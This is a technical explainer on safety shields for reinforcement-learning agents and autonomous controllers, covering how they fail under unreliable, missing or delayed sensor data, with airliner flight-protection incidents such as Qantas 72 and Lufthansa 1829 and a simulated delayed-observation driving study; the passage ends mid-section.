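# Safety shields that keep working when sensor data is unreliable or missing

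## What a safety shield does and why it depends on its sensors

A safety shield checks each action an autonomous system proposes, then allows, blocks or replaces it so that a stated safety rule holds. The system can be anything that picks actions, including a neural network that is too large to verify and may still be learning. The shield is much smaller, and engineers compute it from a model of the surroundings and a short list of things that must never happen. For example, a delivery drone's controller can look for the fastest route while its shield only keeps the drone from hitting buildings.

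To judge an action, a shield uses sensor readings to determine the system's current state in that model. These readings can be late, incomplete, noisy or false. Even a shield with a correct safety proof can then allow a fatal action, because the proof applied to a different state from the one the machine is in.

The idea of a shield comes from hardware design. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a small corrective circuit to designs too complex to verify. Its example is a traffic light where a highway meets a farm road. The light's controller may respond to pedestrian buttons, traffic sensors and the weather, but the shield enforces three rules: the two roads never have a green light at the same time, both lights are red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and the green never switches from one road to the other without an all-red phase. The paper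 requires a shield to enforce its rules whatever the controller does (correctness), and to change the controller's output only when necessary and as little as possible (minimum interference). The emergency-vehicle rule depends on a sensor, so if the detector misses an ambulance, the shield won't force the lights to red.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to reinforcement learning, in which a program, called the agent, learns from rewards by trial and error. The agent has to try actions to learn their effects, so it eventually tries harmful ones. Penalizing harmful actions makes them rarer but doesn't rule them out.

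### Before the controller or after it

A shield placed after the controller, usually called a post-shield, passes on the controller's proposed action if it is safe and otherwise substitutes a safe one. A shield placed before the controller, usually called a pre-shield, gives the controller a list of allowed actions to choose from.

*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), an overview in *Communications of the ACM*, compares the filter and the list. A filter works with almost any learning algorithm because it only overwrites the output. But overwriting can slow the agent's exploration, and it obscures which action led to a reward unless the learner credits the reward to the action the machine took. A list leaves the choice with the learner, but it requires an algorithm that accepts a mask of forbidden actions. Some evidence favors having the shield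 in place from the start of training. In the experiments of *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023), agents that trained under a shield did better than agents that received one only after training, because the strategies learned without a shield could conflict with what it permitted.

Control engineers mostly use the filter form of a shield. For a continuous command such as speed or thrust, they call it a safety filter. It changes the command only as much as safety requires, often using control barrier functions.

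### Working backwards from the crash

Könighofer and colleagues explain the computation with the example of a drone that moves north, east, south or west over a grid with columns 1 to 6 and rows A to F. Wind from the southwest can push the drone off course. If it heads north from cell 4A, it arrives in 4B or drifts into 5B. A building occupies 5A and 5B, and the drone must not crash into it.

For an absolute guarantee, the wind is treated as an opponent. The drone picks a move, then the wind picks one of the possible outcomes. The drone wins if it never enters an unsafe state. A game with this winning condition is called a safety game, and solving it means finding every state from which the drone can win no matter what the wind does.

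The procedure runs backwards. It begins by marking the unsafe cells, 5A and 5B. It then marks as dangerous any cell where, whichever move the drone picks, the wind has a reply that lands it in a marked cell. Cell 4A qualifies on the two moves that the article draws, since north can end in 5B and east ends in 5A or 5B. The next pass repeats the test with the larger marked set. From 3A, north leads to 3B or 4B and east leads to 4A or 4B, so once 4B has a mark, 3A gets one too, although a drone in 3A is still a full cell away from touching anything. The procedure stops when a pass adds no new cell. In symbols, with D₀ as the set of unsafe states:

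Dₖ₊₁ = Dₖ ∪ { s : for every action a, some reply of the environment leads from s into Dₖ }

The states left unmarked at the end form the winning region, the set of states from which some choice of actions avoids every unsafe state, whatever the environment does. Each has at least one action whose every outcome stays inside the region, because otherwise the procedure would have marked it. The shield allows exactly those actions, so a drone that starts in the winning region can stay there forever, and the shield never overrides a controller that would have stayed there anyway.

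A shield differs from an alarm because it looks ahead. In an example from Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before the edge, when nothing abnormal has happened yet.

The running time grows only linearly with the size of the game graph, but the graph can be huge. Designers shrink it by leaving out details that don't affect safety, such as the temperature or the drone's destination. In one demonstration, Könighofer and colleagues added a second drone and modelled it as trying to ram the first. Averaged over five runs, the shielded agent learned to deliver its package in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent needed, and it never collided. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but it collided many times during training.

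### Allowing a small risk

Modeling the environment as a worst-case opponent gives a rare, strong gust the same weight as an everyday breeze. If the gust can never be excluded, the winning region may be tiny or empty. We can instead restore the probabilities, which turns the game into a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state s and action a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) for each possible next state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

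The shield now needs a risk threshold ε and a horizon of h steps. Let x(s, h) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from s within h steps. It equals 1 if s is unsafe, and 0 for any other state when h = 0. For the rest,

x(s, h) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · x(s′, h − 1)

where the sum runs over all next states s′. The sum for one particular action is that action's risk: the chance of disaster if the agent takes it now and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows the action if the risk is at most ε. Suppose the wind diverts the drone one time in twenty and cell 4B carries no danger of its own. Going north from 4A then has a risk of 0.05, which passes at ε = 0.05 and fails at ε = 0.03.

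The shield needs a finite horizon because, given unlimited time, an event with a tiny probability at every step will happen almost surely, and the shield would be nearly as strict as the worst-case one. Könighofer and colleagues suggest setting the horizon to the mission time, the expected battery life or the duration of a safety procedure. In their test, the wind displaced the drone with 5% probability and the horizon was 20 steps. With ε = 0, the drone flew around a building and ended with a lower reward. With ε at 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings, keeping slightly more distance than the unshielded drone did. It also learned faster, and got a higher reward than with no shield or with ε = 0.

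As the article acknowledges, the threshold applies to each decision separately, so the risks add up over a trip. Take a four-step task where action A is harmless, action B fails with probability 0.1, and the overall limit is also 0.1. The shield allows B at every step, since an agent that switches to A afterwards stays within the limit. But an agent that takes B four times fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) proves that when a shield applies one threshold λ to every action, the probability of reaching an unsafe state over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ, provided the system starts safe and never runs out of allowed actions. At λ = 0.01 and 100 steps, this bound is already 63%, so even a threshold that looks strict can guarantee very little over a long mission.

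*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, no shield can keep the total risk within a limit strictly between 0 and 1 and also leave every safe controller alone. In the paper's counterexample, chance sends the agent to one of two places, each with a harmless action and a ruinous one, and the limit on the probability of ruin is 0.5. A policy that would take the ruinous action in only one of the places is within the limit, but a policy that would take it in both is certain to fail. The shield observes only the place where the agent arrives, so it cannot distinguish the two policies and must either interfere with a safe one or allow the unsafe one.

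### When no action passes

A state is stuck when the shield allows no action in it. Scarbro and colleagues showed that a shield with a fixed horizon can lead a system into such states even with perfect perception. This happens because a shield that checks only three steps ahead does not block a move into a dead end whose danger is four steps away.

When no action meets the shield's risk threshold, the machine still has to do something, so designers specify a fallback, such as braking, landing or handing over to a person. Another option is to take the least risky action available. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a library that does this automatically when it restricts an agent's choices. This keeps the machine moving, but the threshold no longer limits the risk. If the least risky action has a risk of 0.6, the machine still takes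 it. Scarbro and colleagues prefer to leave the list of allowed actions empty and treat that as an early warning that autonomous control should end. This suits a vehicle that can simply stop, but a drone in mid-air has no equally safe way to do nothing.

### Where the sensors come in

The explanation so far assumed that the shield knows the current state, meaning how things actually are. A running shield has only an observation, which is what the sensors report about that state. In Pranger and Könighofer's library, the user supplies a short function that turns each observation into a state of the model, and the shield looks up the allowed actions for that state. If the function returns 3A while the drone hovers in 4A, the shield allows the actions that are safe in 3A, which may be unsafe in 4A.

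Könighofer and colleagues list as a drawback of the method that a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly, although it can ensure that the drone never reaches a state labelled "collision". The shield's guarantees hold relative to its model, which does not cover a misread billboard or an unrecognised power line.

The phrase "robust shielding" often refers to robustness against uncertain dynamics, meaning uncertainty about what actions do, rather than against unreliable sensing. For example, *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) replaces each transition probability with a set of candidates and guards against the worst of them, but its shield still reads the safety-relevant state correctly. Better knowledge of the dynamics does not fix uncertain sensing, just as knowing how icy the road is does not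 help a driver see through a fogged windscreen.

The standard model for uncertain sensing is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). It adds to an MDP a set of possible observations z and a probability O(z | s) of each observation in each state. When the observations are the outputs of a perception system, such as a camera with a neural network behind it, those probabilities are a perception model. The system can then maintain a belief: a probability for each possible current state, given everything observed and done so far. After action a and observation z, the new belief is

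b′(s′) ∝ O(z | s′) · Σ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

with the sum over all previous states s. The sum predicts where the action may have led, the factor in front favours states that fit the new reading, and a final rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The belief support is a coarser summary that keeps the set of states that are still possible but discards their probabilities. For rules that permit no risk at all, only the support matters, because even a state with a one-in-a-million probability has to be considered. *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) uses the fact that two beliefs with the same support are either both winning or both losing.

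Suppose a robot is in a corridor that ends in a staircase. It may be far from the stairs, one step short of the edge, or at the edge. Moving forward takes it one position closer, and from the edge it falls. Waiting is always safe. The walls look the same everywhere, and the robot's belief is 0.90 for far, 0.08 for one step short and 0.02 for the edge. Moving forward is safe in the first two states, but a shield that works from the belief support must block it because the robot could be at the edge. If the robot is actually far from the stairs, this is an example of conservatism, where the shield blocks a safe action because the available information doesn't establish that it is safe.

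Other ways of summarizing the same evidence lead to different decisions. The state estimate, the single best guess of the current state, is "far", so a shield that relied on it would allow the move. A shield with a 5% threshold on immediate risk would also allow it, because the risk is 2%. If the robot moves and does not fall, the belief becomes about 0.92 that it is one step short of the edge and 0.08 that it is at the edge, so the same threshold blocks the next step. One reliable reading from a floor sensor that detects the edge would show whether that step is safe.

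A shield computed for known states, as in the drone game, can fail when the state is uncertain, even if at run time it allows only actions that are safe in every possible state. Suppose a vehicle that cannot stop in time has an obstacle ahead, either on its left or on its right. Each of the two states is winning on its own, since the vehicle can swerve to the free side. But when both are possible, no swerve is safe in both, and the shield has no action to allow. A sound shield must keep the vehicle out of such situations, so Junges and colleagues solve the problem over belief supports instead of single states. Their shield allows an action only if every support it can lead to lies in the winning region, and every support in that region must have at least one such action.

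The 36 cells of the drone's grid could give up to 2³⁶ − 1 supports, nearly 69 billion, although observations rule many of them out. But a program can track the support without knowing any probabilities. It needs only the graph of possible transitions and observations, as Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) point out in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. If the rule is only to avoid certain states, the shield still works when the graph includes transitions that never occur in reality. Leaving out a transition or observation that can occur is dangerous. For example, if a sensor produces a reading that the model treats as impossible in the true state, the update removes that state from the support, and the shield then checks actions only against states the machine is not in.

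### What sensing faults cost a braking car

Each sensor fault increases the distance a car's shield must allow for stopping. Suppose a car travels at 10 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s². Its shield must start braking while the car can still stop within the clear stretch of road that its range sensor measures. With perfect sensing and nothing else moving, the car needs v²/2a = 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m to stop.

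| Fault, added to those above it | Extra room | Total needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 m |
| Readings arrive 0.5 s late | 10 × 0.5 = 5 m | 15 m |
| Range may read 2 m too long | 2 m | 17 m |
| An unseen pedestrian may be approaching at 1.5 m/s | 1.5 × 2.5 = 3.75 m | 20.75 m |

The pedestrian has 2.5 seconds to walk because the car brakes for two seconds after a half-second delay. The faults interact because a longer delay would give the pedestrian more time to walk. Delay-resilient shields model late observations as part of the safety game.

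If the shield ignores all this and brakes when the sensor reads 10 m, the true distance at the time of the measurement was 8 m in the worst case. By the time the reading arrives, the car has covered 5 m and the pedestrian 0.75 m, which leaves 2.25 m between them. The car hits the pedestrian at about 9 m/s, even though the shield applied its rule correctly.

A shield that allows for sensor faults restricts the car on every trip, even when the sensor is accurate and the road is empty. To keep driving at 10 m/s, the car needs more than twice as much clear road as it would with a shield that ignores the faults. By the same calculation, if the car can see only 10 m ahead, the shield limits it to about 5.4 m/s.

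## Airliners whose flight protections received false sensor data

Airliners have carried a kind of shield since 1988, when regulators certified the Airbus A320, the first civil aircraft to give computers full authority over its flight controls. In a fly-by-wire aircraft like this, the pilot's sidestick has no mechanical link to most of the control surfaces. It sends electrical signals to computers, which work out how far to move each surface, including the elevators, the hinged panels on the tail that raise and lower the nose. The computers can therefore override the pilot. They do so under a set of rules called flight-envelope protection, which is meant to stop the aircraft from stalling, flying too fast, pitching or rolling too steeply, or overstressing its structure. The pilot or autopilot is the controller, and the protection is a post-shield.

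These flight protections follow rules that engineers write and that stay the same from flight to flight. They use no machine learning. Airbus specified the A330's rules in a formal graphical language with strictly defined symbols, according to *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on a Qantas accident.

The A330 has three levels of flight protection. Under "normal law", all protections are active. After certain failures, the computers switch to "alternate law", which drops some protections, including the one against stalling. Further failures lead to "direct law", in which the control surfaces simply follow the pilot's stick. The shield is thus designed to switch off in stages when its equipment or data can no longer support it.

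### Measuring the angle of attack

Stall protection depends on the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. This differs from pitch, the angle between the aircraft's body and the horizon. Above a critical angle of attack, the wing stalls: the airflow over it becomes turbulent and lift drops. The protection then commands the nose down, which reduces the angle of attack and restores lift. An A330 typically flies at an angle of attack of 1 to 10°, and at about 2 to 3° in cruise.

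The sensor is a small vane on the fuselage that turns to line up with the airflow. An A330 has three, and each feeds its own air data unit, which passes a corrected angle to the flight control computers. The computers compare the three values 25 times a second. If one differs from the median by more than a set threshold for over a second, the computers ignore that air data source for the rest of the flight.

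For most quantities, the A330's computers also use the median. With readings of 2°, 3° and 50°, the median is 3°, and the 50° reading has no effect. But vanes 2 and 3 are close together on the right side of the nose, while vane 1 is on the left. When the aircraft slips sideways through the air, the two on the right can both be wrong in the same way. This happened in December 1991 during a test flight of the A340, which shares most of its systems with the A330, and the computers discarded the one correct source.

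Airbus then redesigned the calculation to use the average of vanes 1 and 2, one from each side, and to keep vane 3 mainly for comparison. An average is more easily distorted than a median, so the new version also had to filter out brief false readings.

### Qantas 72: a false reading at the wrong moment

The A330's filter held on to the last good value. In outline:

1. If vane 1 or vane 2 strayed too far from the median of all three, the computer stopped using their current readings and kept its last valid value for 1.2 seconds.
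2. If the stray reading lasted more than one second, the computer discarded that source, and after the hold it averaged the two that remained.
3. If the reading recovered sooner, the computer took a fresh average of vanes 1 and 2 when the hold ended. It accepted this first value without checking it against vane 3 and without its usual limit on how fast the value could change.

The design used an unchecked value in step 3 because Airbus considered 1.2 seconds the longest that an aircraft could safely rely on an old angle while maneuvering. The computer therefore had to obtain a current angle before it could start another hold. A longer hold would have kept out more false readings but risked missing a real stall.

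On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when one of its air data units began to send out bursts of false values. The unit had probably combined the value of one quantity with the label of another, and it marked the results as valid. Most of the false angles did no harm because the filter removed them. Two minutes later, two spikes arrived 1.2 seconds apart. Airbus's simulations, which ATSB reports, reproduced the recorded elevator movement with this sequence:

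| Time after the first spike began | Vane 1 | Vane 2 | Value used for control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just before | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | False spike, under 1 s long | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° (second spike) | 2.3° | about 26° |
| About 1.6 s | Normal again | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

Neither spike lasted long enough for the computer to discard the unit that sent it. A unit that had failed completely would have been less dangerous, because the one-second rule would have removed it before the hold ended.

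When its angle-of-attack value was 26°, the computer commanded 10° of nose-down elevator: 4° from the stall protection and 6° from a rule that counters a swept-wing aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed. The limit on the rate of change, meant to smooth out false jumps, then slowed the value's return to the true angle. The captain's pull on the stick had no effect for about 1.8 seconds.

The nose dropped to 8.4° below the horizon, and the acceleration threw almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. The pitch-down injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew, including 12 people seriously. The aircraft lost 690 feet before the captain returned it to cruising altitude. A second, weaker pitch-down followed less than three minutes after the first. By then, the false angles had also caused mismatches between the paired channels that check each computer's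 work, and the resulting faults had put the aircraft into alternate law. It flew the rest of the way without stall protection and landed safely at Learmonth in Western Australia.

Averaging made the false value harder to detect. A range check in the computers would have switched off stall protection if the angle used for control had gone outside −10° to +30°. A reading of 50.6° is outside that range, but its average with a correct reading of 2.3° is inside it. The ATSB's list of features that could have prevented the problem or reduced its effect includes range checks on the individual readings, limits on how fast each reading could change, and comparisons with the aircraft's pitch.

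In the safety assessment, Airbus had considered a pitch-down that the crew could not counteract and rated it "hazardous". The engineers identified only one way it could happen, the simultaneous failure of two air data sources, and calculated that this would occur less than once in a billion flight hours. The engineers knew that individual spikes occurred, but neither Airbus nor the unit's manufacturer had seen a unit that produced them repeatedly. The ATSB concluded that systematically checking every type of input in each mode of the algorithm, and especially in the transitions between modes, would probably have revealed the flaw. The game-solving methods used for newer shields search exhaustively in this way, but only over the sensor behavior that their model includes.

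The ATSB found one accident of this type in more than 28 million flight hours, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That rate was within the range that certification guidance accepted for a hazardous failure, but Airbus redesigned the algorithm to remove the flaw.

The investigators never established what set off the faulty unit. They considered a high-energy particle striking one of its chips, but had too little evidence to decide. Investigators suspected a similar cause in 2025, after a JetBlue A320 pitched down in cruise. A post-incident report attributed the event to a malfunction in a flight control computer, according to AirlineGeeks' *A320 Fleet Hit With Emergency Flight-Control Directive* (2025). AVweb's *EASA Issues Emergency Directive On A320 Aircraft* says that investigators linked it to data corrupted by intense solar radiation. Better vanes would not prevent that kind of fault,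 because correct sensor data can still be corrupted inside the computer that applies the protection.

### Lufthansa 1829: two frozen sensors against one

The A320 family processes the angle of attack differently and has no 1.2-second hold, so the ATSB judged that the Qantas spikes would not have significantly affected it. But the A320 family was vulnerable to another fault. On 5 November 2014, Lufthansa flight 1829, an A321 with 109 people on board, took off from Bilbao in the rain. According to the *Interim Report* (2015) by the BFU, Germany's accident investigation bureau, vanes 1 and 2 froze during the climb, about eight minutes after take-off. The angle used for control stayed near 4.5°, an ordinary value.

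The A321's stall protection uses two angles. AlphaProt is the angle at which the protection takes over, and AlphaMax is the highest angle the pilot can then command, by pulling the stick all the way back. Both fall as the Mach number (the aircraft's speed relative to the speed of sound) rises. The frozen reading became dangerous when AlphaProt fell below it, to 4.2°, as the aircraft climbed and accelerated.

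The autopilot disconnects only when the angle of attack exceeds AlphaProt by one degree, so at first nothing happened. Then the captain noticed that the protection band on his speed display was rising unusually fast. The co-pilot disengaged the autopilot to lower the nose a little, and the protection took control at once.

In a real stall, lowering the nose reduces the measured angle, and the protection stops pushing once the angle reaches the target. But a frozen vane's reading doesn't change, so the computers kept pushing the nose down, and any gain in speed lowered the target further. Within about a minute, the aircraft was descending at 4,000 feet per minute, although the co-pilot had pulled the stick three-quarters of the way back. The captain took over, pulled it fully back, and leveled off at about 27,000 feet, roughly 4,000 feet below where the descent began.

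The pilot then had to hold the stick more than halfway back to keep the aircraft level. While the protection is active, the stick's position commands an angle of attack between AlphaProt and AlphaMax, and staying level meant commanding roughly the angle at which the vanes had frozen. If AlphaMax had fallen below that angle, even a full pull would not have been enough. Airbus later warned crews of this possibility.

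The third vane worked throughout, but the computers used only sources 1 and 2 for control as long as those two passed the comparison. About a minute after the protection took over, the computers rejected source 3, which was correct, because it differed too much from the other two.

The same mistake then misled the people diagnosing the problem. A maintenance message named sensor 3, and the airline's technicians on the ground suggested by text message that the crew switch off source 3 if necessary. The crew did so without effect and switched it back on. After reviewing the three angles, which they had also received by data link, the technicians suggested that vanes 1 and 2 might be frozen. When the crew switched off source 2, the computers had too few accepted sources left and changed to alternate law. The stall protection stopped, and the captain could release the stick after almost an hour.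 The aircraft landed safely in Munich.

In an earlier case, in 2008, water froze in two of an A320's vanes near Perpignan, France, three days after workers had rinsed the aircraft. The crew, unaware of the fault, lost control during low-speed checks, and all seven people on board died, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. A vane frozen at a low angle creates the opposite danger to the one over Spain, because its reading stays low while the true angle rises and so can't trigger the protection.

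Calculations that make a double sensor failure look almost impossible are reliable only if the sensors rarely fail for the same reason. Identical vanes on the same aircraft are exposed to the same rain and cold. EASA's *AD 2014-0103* (2014), a directive the European regulator issued before the Lufthansa flight, warned that two or three vanes blocked at the same angle could set off a pitch-down. After the incident, Airbus told A320-family crews to respond to such a pitch-down by switching off two of the three air data sources, which forces the aircraft into alternate law. The US regulator, the FAA, later ordered A320-family operators to install software that better detects blocked vanes, including several blocked at once.

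### Air France 447: the protections withdraw

On 1 June 2009, an Air France A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris lost reliable airspeed readings over the Atlantic. Ice crystals had probably blocked its pitot probes, the forward-facing tubes that measure airspeed from air pressure. Unlike the frozen vanes on the Lufthansa flight, the probes produced readings that disagreed with each other. French investigators found that this inconsistency led to "autopilot disconnection and a reconfiguration to alternate law", as quoted in AIN's *BEA Releases Air France 447 Accident Final Report* (2012). According to the Flight Safety Foundation, the designers intended this response.

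The BFU's description of the A321 suggests that bad airspeed data can make stall protection unreliable even when the vanes work, because the protection's threshold depends on the Mach number. If the measured speed is too low, the threshold will be too high and the protection may act late, while if it is too high, the protection may push the nose down when the wing is not close to a stall.

After the autopilot disconnected, the flying pilot made nose-up inputs, and the aircraft climbed, slowed and stalled. Stall protection is designed to override such inputs, but it is not available in alternate law. The stall warning still worked. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, it sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and the co-pilots had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude with unreliable airspeed. The crew did not recover from the stall, and all 228 people on board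 died.

The probes contributed to the stall only indirectly. The loss of airspeed data was temporary, and the investigators also attributed the accident to the pilots' inappropriate control inputs. Even so, when a shield withdraws, control passes to a fallback, which here was a surprised crew with some unreliable instruments.

### The Boeing 737 MAX: from one sensor to two

The original Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX relied on one angle-of-attack vane without comparing it with the aircraft's second vane. When the angle of attack appeared too high, MCAS lowered the nose by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the large adjustable surface at the tail. The FAA, as quoted by the Senate Commerce Committee, concluded that false data from that single sensor could activate MCAS and drive the nose down. MCAS could also repeat its command. Leeham News' *FAA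 recertifies Boeing 737 MAX* reports 24 rounds of opposing commands from the pilots and MCAS on Lion Air flight 610 before the pilots lost control. The Lion Air crash in 2018 and the crash of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in 2019 killed a total of 346 people.

The redesigned MCAS compares the readings from both angle-of-attack vanes. Jalopnik's *Here's Everything Boeing Did To Fix The 737 MAX*, drawing on the FAA's summary, reports that MCAS no longer uses these readings if they differ by more than 5.5°. Speed Trim, the wider function that includes MCAS, also switches off. When two sensors disagree, the system can detect that at least one is wrong but not which one. With a third sensor, it could outvote a single faulty one.

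The comparison won't detect two vanes that are wrong by similar amounts, as on the Lufthansa flight. Boeing therefore also limited the effect of a false activation. MCAS can now make only one nose-down input per high-angle event, and the limit no longer resets when pilots use their trim switches. AVweb adds that the FAA required a cap on the total nose-down trim. A cockpit alert that the vanes disagree, which previously worked only with an optional display, became standard.

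### Whether to act or withdraw

Conflicting sensor readings can leave stall protection without an action that is safe whichever reading is correct. When one reading indicates a stall and another indicates normal cruise, pushing the nose down is necessary if the first is correct and dangerous if the second is. Leaving the pilot's command alone risks letting a real stall continue. The designers have to choose which mistake to make more likely, and the better choice depends on how often the sensors fail and how well the aircraft flies without this protection.

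One argument for keeping a protection active despite faulty data is that small faults are common. Airbus knew that spikes in the angle of attack could occur on many flights. If every spike had switched off the protection, crews would often have flown without it, usually for no good reason. The same unit that failed on Qantas 72 had produced false values for 30 minutes on a flight in 2006, with spurious stall warnings but no reported effect on the flight path. A second argument, illustrated by Air France 447, is that conditions that disable sensors, such as ice at night over an ocean, are also hard conditions for a crew that suddenly has to fly by hand, so the shield may switch off just when the pilots are most likely to need it.

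Withdrawing the protection makes more sense when the aircraft is easy to fly without it and a false activation is hard to resist. Leeham News argues that little is lost when MCAS and the rest of Speed Trim switch off on the 737 MAX, because neither is needed to fly the aircraft. The Lufthansa crew's aircraft was difficult to control with its stall protection on and flew normally with it off, because only two sensor readings were wrong. The argument for withdrawing is weaker when an aircraft is near a real stall, and it assumes that the pilots know the protection is off and have practiced flying without it.

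A rule that withdraws a protection when sensors disagree does not help when false readings agree. On the Lufthansa flight, two vanes gave matching false readings, so the computers accepted them and left the protection active. The strongest part of the MCAS redesign may therefore be the limit on its authority, which still applies when the sensor comparison misses a fault.

Airbus had limited the A330's stall protection in a related way near the ground, where a false pitch-down would be most dangerous. Below 500 feet, the measured angle of attack must stay above the threshold for two seconds before the protection acts. A false spike from one vane can't last that long, because the computers discard the source after one second. However, the protection also responds two seconds later to a real stall, at a height where the crew has little room to recover.

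## A simulated car whose observations arrive late

The A330's flight computers used an old angle of attack for 1.2 seconds at a time as if it were current. A shield that receives old data can instead work out everything that may have happened since, and allow only actions that are safe in all of those cases. *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* (Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues, 2023) builds shields of this kind and tests them in a driving simulator. In its model, observations arrive late but are accurate, complete and in the right order.

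*You May Delay, but Time Will Not* (Larsen and Zimmermann, 2025) lists common causes of delay. Object recognition takes time to compute, noise filters add further delay, networks take time to carry messages, and motors take time to respond. A slow motor delays the action rather than the observation, but the two problems are mathematically equivalent. In both, the controller must choose an action before it can observe the state in which the action will take effect.

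### An old state and a list of actions

Time in the model runs in steps, and observations arrive at most δ steps late. In the worst case, the shield has the state from δ steps ago and the δ actions the machine has taken since, which are called pending because the shield has not yet observed their results. From these it can compute the forward set, which contains every state that the machine and its surroundings may have reached by now, whatever the environment did. The forward set is a belief support, and the next action has to be safe in every state in the set.

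Suppose a pedestrian can move 1 m per half-second step. With a delay of three steps, the pedestrian may be up to 3 m from the reported position, in any direction. The car's own position is known exactly, because in this model the pending actions determine it.

The shield must therefore store the pending actions. *Towards Responsible AI* (Cano Córdoba, 2025), a doctoral thesis that generalizes the 2023 work, gives an example with a one-step delay and two possible actions, a and b. Repeating the last action is safe, but switching to the other may be unsafe. A shield that has stored the last action can therefore allow it again. A shield that has only the old state can't rule out danger from either action, so it has no action to allow.

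### Raising the delay one step at a time

The method for solving these delayed safety games comes from Chen, Fränzle and colleagues (2020), in *Indecision and delays are the parents of failure*. It begins with the ordinary game without delay, which gives a set of allowed actions for each state s. Call this set Allowed₀(s). The algorithm then raises the delay d from 1 to δ. At each delay, it considers every observed state s with every list of pending actions a₁, …, a_d, oldest first, and computes

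Allowed_d(s; a₁, …, a_d) = ⋂ Allowed_{d−1}(s′; a₂, …, a_d)

where the intersection runs over every state s′ that can follow s after action a₁. Once the observation of s′ arrives, the shield will have one pending action fewer to account for, and the previous round has already solved that problem. Since the shield doesn't yet know which s′ occurred, it keeps only the actions that are safe after all of them.

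Sometimes the intersection is empty, as it was for the vehicle that could not tell which way to swerve. The algorithm then removes the earlier actions that could lead to this situation. This may leave other situations without a safe action, so the algorithm repeats the process until nothing changes. A state is uncontrollable at delay d if the shield has no safe action there, whichever actions are pending. The algorithm discards such states before moving on to delay d + 1.

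Discarding them loses nothing, because a longer delay never makes the game easier. A strategy that wins with a delay of three steps also wins with a delay of two, since the controller can ignore the newest observation. *Synthesizing Controllers for Safety Games under Delayed Information* (Chen, Fränzle and Li, 2021) describes the DGame tool, which uses the same procedure to report the delay at which the controller no longer has a winning strategy.

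No observation arrives during the first δ steps of a run, so the algorithm also computes opening actions that are safe to take without one.

Even with the discarding, the worst-case cost grows exponentially with the delay, because the number of possible lists of pending actions does. With |A| actions there are |A|^δ lists for each observed state. Cano Córdoba puts the total cost at the order of

δ · |S| · |E| · |A|^δ

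where |S| is the number of states in which the agent moves and |E| is the largest number of replies available to the environment. In the intersection experiment described below, the positions and speeds of two cars give about 1.15 million combinations. With three actions and a delay of three steps, each combination has 27 lists, so the full table would have about 31 million entries.

### Which safe action to substitute

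A post-shield must choose a replacement for each action it blocks, and Cano Córdoba and colleagues define two scores for making that choice:

- The controllability of a state is the longest delay at which the state is still controllable, up to a chosen cutoff.
- The robustness of a state is the number of steps on the shortest path from it to an unsafe state.

Both scores apply to a known state, but the shield doesn't know the current state. It averages the score over the possible current states that each candidate action would leave, and picks the action with the highest average. The 2023 paper averages over the forward set. The thesis weights each state by the number of routes that lead to it, which amounts to assuming that the environment moves at random. This assumption would be dangerous in the safety analysis, which treats the environment as an opponent. Here the shield uses it only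 to rank actions that have already passed that analysis, so if it is wrong, the car may be less efficient but not less safe.

The two scores can lead to different choices. In an example from the thesis, a robot on a grid has to avoid two forbidden cells, and the environment may push it one cell after each move. A one-step-old observation shows the robot directly beside a forbidden cell, and its pending action is a move up. Only up and left are safe next. Going left gives an average controllability of 74/26, against 73/26 for going up, so a shield that maximizes controllability chooses left, while one that maximizes robustness chooses up.

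Cano Córdoba proves that the gap between the scores can be arbitrarily large. A state can be many steps from danger and still be uncontrollable if the environment makes a hidden choice early on that later determines which action is fatal. If the environment has only one possible move each time, the shield can calculate the current state exactly, so even a state close to danger can be controllable at any delay. Robustness takes much less computation, since one search through the game graph gives the score for every state, whereas controllability requires solving the game for each delay up to the cutoff.

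### Two cars and a crosswalk

For the driving tests, Cano Córdoba and colleagues used CARLA, an open driving simulator, and made its standard automated driver more reckless. They described their work as the first to integrate shields in a realistic driving simulator. Each step of the game lasted 0.5 seconds, and they tested delays of zero to three steps. To allow for the differences between the simple game and the simulator's continuous physics, they overestimated the cars' acceleration and underestimated their braking.

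In the first scenario, two cars approach an intersection without signals, and the shield controls one of them. The game records each car's distance from the crossing in steps of 2 m and its speed in steps of 1 m/s. Each car can coast, or it can accelerate or brake at 2 m/s². During a delay of 1.5 seconds, the other car's speed may therefore rise or fall by up to 3 m/s, which puts the car up to 2.25 m ahead of or behind where it would be if it had coasted.

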